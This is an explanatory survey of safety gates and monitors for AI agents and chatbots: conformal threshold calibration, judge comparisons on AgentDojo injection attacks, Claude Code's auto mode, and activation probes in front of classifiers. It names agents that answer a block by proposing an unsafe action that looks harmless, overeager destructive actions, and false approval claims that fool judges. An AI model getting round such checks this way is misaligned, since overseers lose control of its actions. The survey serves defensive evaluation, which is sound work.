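A gate can do better only if its judge has more information and uses it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from an untrusted source. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than guess. When the judges also saw the source, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs, while a model with 3 billion gave both calls the same score in 108 pairs.

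The chance of a miss also grows over a long task. If the assistant proposes ten unsafe emails and the gate has an independent 20% chance of missing each one, at least one gets through 89% of the time.

### A certificate that may require blocking everything

Designers rarely know the rates in such a table and have to estimate them from examples. Conformal calibration, which also sets thresholds for latent safety filters, gives a guarantee without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. The designer collects $n$ violations, has the judge score them, and chooses an acceptable miss rate $\delta$. The threshold is the $k$-th lowest of these scores, where

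$$k=\lfloor (n+1)\,\delta\rfloor.$$

With 39 violations and a $\delta$ of 10%, $k$ is 4. The gate misses a new violation only if the violation's score is below the fourth lowest of those 39. If the new violation comes from the same source as the other 39, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 40, so the chance of a miss is at most 4 in 40.

With 17 violations and a $\delta$ of 5%, the formula gives 0.9, which rounds down to zero. There is no zeroth-lowest score, so the gate has to block everything. Blocking everything satisfies the certificate, but the assistant can no longer send any email.

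A 5% target requires at least 19 example violations. Dividing the 5% equally among the steps of a 20-step task leaves 0.25% for each step, which requires at least 399. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this division but requires recordings of whole tasks that resemble future ones. More examples do not help if the judge scores some violations as low as harmless actions, because a strict target then puts the threshold so low that the gate blocks nearly everything.

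The guarantee also fails if someone manipulates the text the judge sees, because future violations then no longer resemble the examples. When Ray added a short false claim of prior approval, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold.

### Twenty-three judges on the same instructions

Ray compared 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents under attack. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. The judges' AUROC ranged from 66.0% to 85.8%. Larger models were not consistently better, and after correcting for the number of comparisons, no judge was demonstrably better than Gemma-2-9B, which has 9 billion parameters and scored 81.3%. Some judges may still be better, because with so few instructions the test could reliably detect only differences of at least about ten percentage points.

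To calibrate the gates, Ray repeatedly split the data in half, which left only 17 or 18 attackers' goals for setting the threshold. At a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 gates therefore had to block everything. At a 10% target, the gate with Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of the goals, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as 26.4%.

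These figures are probably too pessimistic for a real gate, because the judges were given an instruction without the conversation before it, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless to anyone who doesn't know who wrote them. On a separate set of 60 complete tool calls, the judges were calibrated to a 10% miss rate. The judge with 7 billion parameters then wrongly blocked 3% of safe calls, the one with 3 billion wrongly blocked 58%, and the one with half a billion blocked every call.

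Llama Guard 3, a ready-made guard model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content, also performed differently depending on the test cases. It missed 15% of the violations among the complete tool calls and 46% of AgentDojo's attack goals. Its rate of false blocks was about 10% in both tests.

### When a block changes the next proposal

The frontier assumes that the gate's decisions do not affect which actions the agent proposes. A real agent may respond to a block by asking the user, giving up, or trying to reach the same goal in a way that looks less harmful. Recordings made without a gate contain none of these responses.

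Ray illustrates the problem with a small model in which the agent makes one proposal and, if the gate blocks it, a second one. The judge gives the first proposal a high score 40% of the time. The first proposal is unsafe 80% of the time if it scores high and 20% of the time if it scores low. The second proposal always gets a low score, but it is unsafe 60% of the time if the first scored high. These probabilities give the following results for 1,000 runs.

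| Gate | Unsafe runs | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | 0 |
| Blocks high scores, as predicted from ungated runs | 120 | 80 |
| Blocks high scores, in live use | 360 | 80 |
| Also blocks the second proposal after a high score | 120 | 240 |

Judging by the recordings, blocking high scores would prevent 320 of the 440 unsafe runs. In live use it prevents only 80, because most of the agents it stops then make an unsafe proposal that the judge scores as low. A gate that stores the earlier score can stop these too, but it makes three times as many false blocks as estimated from the recordings.

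If at most 5% of runs may be unsafe, the best gate that remembers what it has blocked makes 551 false blocks per 1,000 runs, while the best gate with a fixed threshold makes 1,137. Ray also proves that two agents can look identical in ungated recordings and still require different numbers of false blocks for the same level of safety, so no analysis of those recordings can determine how well a live gate will perform.

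To calculate the best gate, the designer needs a model of how the agent responds to blocked calls. A chain like ProbGuard's, which predicts over many steps, would have to be learned from runs that include blocked calls.

### Rerunning the agent with a gate

Ray then reran a live agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, on AgentDojo, with 949 runs for each gate. Attackers hid instructions in the data the agent read. The two judges used different thresholds, so the results do not show the effect of model size.

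| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped nearly all the attacks, but it did so by blocking 78% of the agent's tool calls. A gate that blocked as many calls at random might also have stopped many attacks, and Ray did not test one. The reduction in successful attacks under the lighter gate could be due to chance. In one group of 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter gate still blocked 85% of the calls there, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

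In a second experiment with 389 matched pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes the agent's later behaviour.

That is plausible, but the agent also varied between runs for other reasons. Without a gate, attackers succeeded 45 times on these 389 tasks in the first experiment and 38 times in the second. Some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate may be due to random variation. Comparing two sets of ungated runs would have shown how many to expect.

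### How other gates have performed

The choice of test cases also matters for gates in commercial use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which classifiers approve or block actions in place of the user. Anthropic developed it to stop overeager actions, such as deleting code branches after misreading an instruction. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that it had become the default for several subscription plans.

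According to gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's figures, the gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 sampled calls and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. That is about nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a stress test with 253 actions. The gate missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (19.8%), so it blocked safe actions about as often as unsafe ones, which is no better than chance. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so a correct decision depended on exactly what the user had authorised. The two miss rates lie on different frontiers, one for everyday mistakes and one for borderline cases.

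False blocks often come from actions that only look dangerous. *StepGuard* (2026) analyses 307 false alarms from a guard that checks each tool call. Harmless uses of sensitive tools caused 43.6% of them, and another 25.7% occurred when the agent encountered something suspicious but handled it safely. Replacing the judge with formal rules may not solve this. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that catch most attacks but raise an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs.

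In tests with simulated robots, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) finds that the share of safe tasks an agent completes is closely and inversely related to the guard's false alarm rate. Without a guard, the agent completed 61.87% of these tasks. A guard that wrongly flagged 2.68% of them lowered this to 59.20%, and one that wrongly flagged 26.76% lowered it to 45.15%.

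An agent may also fail to find a safe action after a verifier blocks an unsafe one. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had two small language models handle airline and retail requests while a verifier rejected actions and gave reasons. In the retail tasks, the verifier stopped 94% of one model's forbidden proposals, but that model completed fewer than 1% of the tasks without a violation. Dantas and colleagues present the study as evidence that blocking single actions does not make whole tasks safe, but note that nobody has replicated it.

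Without the verifier, the same model completed none of the retail tasks safely, which suggests that the verifier did not cause the low figure. The model invented data such as customer or order numbers in about 94% of its retail runs. The 94% interception rate also counts proposals rather than runs, so if the verifier blocks an agent three times and then lets an unsafe proposal through, the result is three interceptions and one unsafe run. Sah and colleagues report that at most 21% of runs recovered after a block, while the verifier multiplied the number of tokens processed by 2.0 to 2.8.

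*OSGuard* (2026) tests an agent that operates a computer on the same tasks with and without a guard. The agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely in both cases, while unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3% with the guard. These percentages are consistent with 45 tasks. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe success, halted another unsafe run, and halted one run that had succeeded safely without it.

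## Cheap probes in front of expensive classifiers

A gate on tool calls runs its judge only when an agent tries to act, but the company behind a public chatbot may want to check every exchange, including the millions about recipes and homework. Anthropic developed such a check for its Claude models, using separate language models trained to recognise dangerous content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the version they considered practical added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude.

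Newer systems screen traffic in stages. An activation probe, which uses much less compute than the classifier, checks every exchange, and the classifier examines only those the probe flags.

### What a probe reads and what it leaves out

A language model computes thousands of activations for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Engineers fit the weights to exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, whereas they can build the boxes around an image network's activations without examples of what the boxes should detect.

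A linear probe reuses activations that the model already computes, so it adds only a multiplication by the probe's weights. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that such a probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a model with 46 layers, a probe on all the layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

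Their probe updates its score with every token, so the service can stop a reply in mid-sentence. The score is a running average, which keeps one odd token from stopping a harmless answer. Training is harder because each label covers a whole exchange, and the harm may begin only halfway through. The training method gives most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so it doesn't penalize the probe for treating a harmless beginning as harmless.

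A classifier that reads the whole exchange does its own computation on the text, so it can, for example, relate a reply to a condition stated much earlier. A linear probe uses the protected model's activations, which also reflect earlier text, but it can detect only what that model has already computed and a weighted sum of the activations can extract.

This makes it hard to separate a dangerous request from a legitimate one on the same subject. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests five probes on 70 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one. A harmful request can score higher than its partner even though no single threshold separates the two groups. Suppose the harmful request scores 8 and the harmless one 6 in a pair about malware, while the scores are 5 and 3 in a pair about locks. A threshold of 5 catches both harmful requests but also flags the harmless one about malware.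 In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Anthropic's probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the company's separate classifiers did.

### What two stages cost

Let $c_1$ be the cost of the probe, $c_2$ the cost of the classifier, both as shares of the cost of running the model, and $q$ the share of exchanges that the probe passes on. The expected cost is

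$$c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

With $c_1 = 0.1\%$, $q = 5\%$ and $c_2 = 25\%$, this is 1.35%, compared with 25% for running the classifier on everything. Halving the probe's overhead would save only 0.05 percentage points, while halving the share passed on would save about 0.63. The formula assumes that flagged exchanges are of average length. If they are twice as long, the total rises to 2.6%.

The formula fits Anthropic's measurements. Before using a probe, Cunningham and colleagues tried a small language model as the first stage. It used about a third as much compute as the main classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the formula gives a total of 0.43 times the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which gives a total of 0.055. This is an eightfold reduction from the small model, the same as they report.

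### Which stage decides

The simplest rule blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. Compared with either stage alone, this rule makes at most as many false blocks and at least as many misses.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 exchanges are harmful. The probe alone would flag 95 of these and about 5,000 harmless exchanges, while the classifier alone would flag 90 harmful exchanges and 100 harmless ones. If the classifier checks only what the probe flags, the two together produce at most 100 false blocks and at least 10 misses. If their errors are independent, there are about 5 false blocks and 14 or 15 misses. If the probe flags everything the classifier would flag, the results are the same as for the classifier alone, with a fraction of the computation. Designers therefore set the probe's threshold low. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can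 tolerate more false alarms because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

Anthropic's 2026 system does not use this strict rule. For exchanges that the probe passes on, it combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Scores of 3 from the probe and −2 from the classifier would combine to 0.75. With a blocking threshold of zero, the system would block the exchange even though the classifier alone would allow it, so the system can produce more false blocks than the classifier alone. A high probe score can also help the system catch a harmful exchange that the classifier would miss. But the classifier never examines exchanges that the probe does not pass on, so the system misses any harmful ones among them.

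Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier adversarial tests, the combination let fewer harmful replies through than either monitor alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on these same exchanges, which favours the combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. The probe allows inputs that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and a language model classifies the rest. This saves computation on obvious cases, but a harmless input that the probe wrongly scores above the upper threshold is blocked without a second check.

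*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) instead sends the classifier the exchanges whose probe scores are closest to the median, then averages the probe's and classifier's scores. That makes sense if about half the exchanges are risky. In ordinary traffic, the median exchange is harmless, so most of the exchanges sent to the classifier would not need a second check.

### Anthropic's figures from ordinary traffic

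Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. The last column counts serious failures, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
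| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The refusal rate in the last row comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system judges real traffic without acting on its verdicts. It covers a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. The rate includes any harmful requests the system correctly refused, so the share of traffic wrongly refused is at most 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000. With the probe, the system used much less compute than the design with two classifiers, but the refusal rate rose from 0.036% to 0.050%.

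Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop in refusals from the original system. The baseline for that figure is the 0.38 percentage points (19 additional refusals in 5,000 conversations) that Sharma and colleagues measured in 2025 under a different set of rules. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, close to the 0.8% calculated from the table (3.5% of the original 23.7%).

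Detection rates are harder to compare. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, the guarded model blocked over 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. They also had people attack an earlier prototype for more than 3,000 hours, and nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result does not show how well the later, more practical version would have withstood the same attacks.

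The 2026 system had one serious failure in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and no attack obtained answers to all eight questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This is good evidence that serious failures are hard to find, but weak evidence that the probe improved robustness. At the failure rate of the design with two classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious failures on average. Even at the rate of the 2025 design, there would be about a one-in-nine chance of seeing one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme fully defeated the design with two classifiers, although nobody in the programme had.

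All these figures come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed conference, but reviewers cannot repeat measurements on private traffic. According to its acknowledgements, the British and American government institutes for AI testing and the research organisation FAR.AI attacked versions of the system, but the paper gives no separate results from them.

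Independent work on other models is less encouraging. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) tests 38 ways of detecting harm from activations on 15 models. Detection from the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same rate of false alarms. However, the improvement tracked the models' decisions to refuse, and a probe that mostly detects a coming refusal adds little protection. Anthropic's tests partly avoid this problem by counting an attack as successful only if the model gave a harmful reply.

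### Longer prompts than in training

Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, applying them only to users' prompts. Most of the probes were trained on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Misses, short harmful prompts | Misses, long harmful prompts |
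|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe that learns which tokens matter | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring short window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Averaging over tokens explains the first row. Suppose 50 consecutive tokens score 4 and all the others score −1. The average is 1.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens and about −1 in one of 10,000. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens gives 4 in both cases. But a longer prompt contains more windows that could score high by accident. One variant that used the highest single-token scores missed no long harmful prompts but flagged 82% of ordinary long ones.

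Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The window probe had a similar overall error after training only on short prompts.

On legitimate security questions, the window probe gave false alarms 6.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.1%, although these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 149 questions. The probe's false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts matters more in practice, because it would mean 7,000 false alarms per million prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that passing uncertain cases to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either monitor alone. They give the share of prompts passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and the error bars are wide.

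Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but the results come from test sets, not from refusals in live use. They state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### When the model underneath changes

Updating the protected model changes its activations, but the probe keeps its old weights and threshold unless someone changes them. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect in 18 tests on 16 updates of public models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update. After the update, the share flagged had at least doubled in ten tests and had fallen by half or more in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

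The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, with AUROC changing by at most 0.0058 in any test. If an update adds 1 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but a threshold of 2 now also flags every prompt that used to score between 1 and 2. A developer who checks only the ranking will not notice the extra flags. In a wider comparison across the models' layers, a check based on AUROC detected 2% of the harmful changes in the false alarm rate. A check that estimated this rate from stored harmless prompts detected 92% and cleared 90% of the cases without such a change.

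If a service blocks everything the probe flags, the largest increase would make it refuse 15% of harmless prompts. In a staged system with the compute figures from the earlier example, the same increase would raise the compute used from 0.35% to 3.9%, and the classifier could still prevent most of the refusals. A shift that made the probe flag fewer harmful exchanges would be more dangerous, because the classifier would never examine the ones the probe missed.

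Shire and Kim corrected the false alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold to flag 1% of them. In the nine tests of their first phase, this brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. The method requires no new labels, but it corrects only the false alarm rate. To find out how many harmful prompts the probe still catches, the developer also has to run labelled harmful prompts through the updated model.
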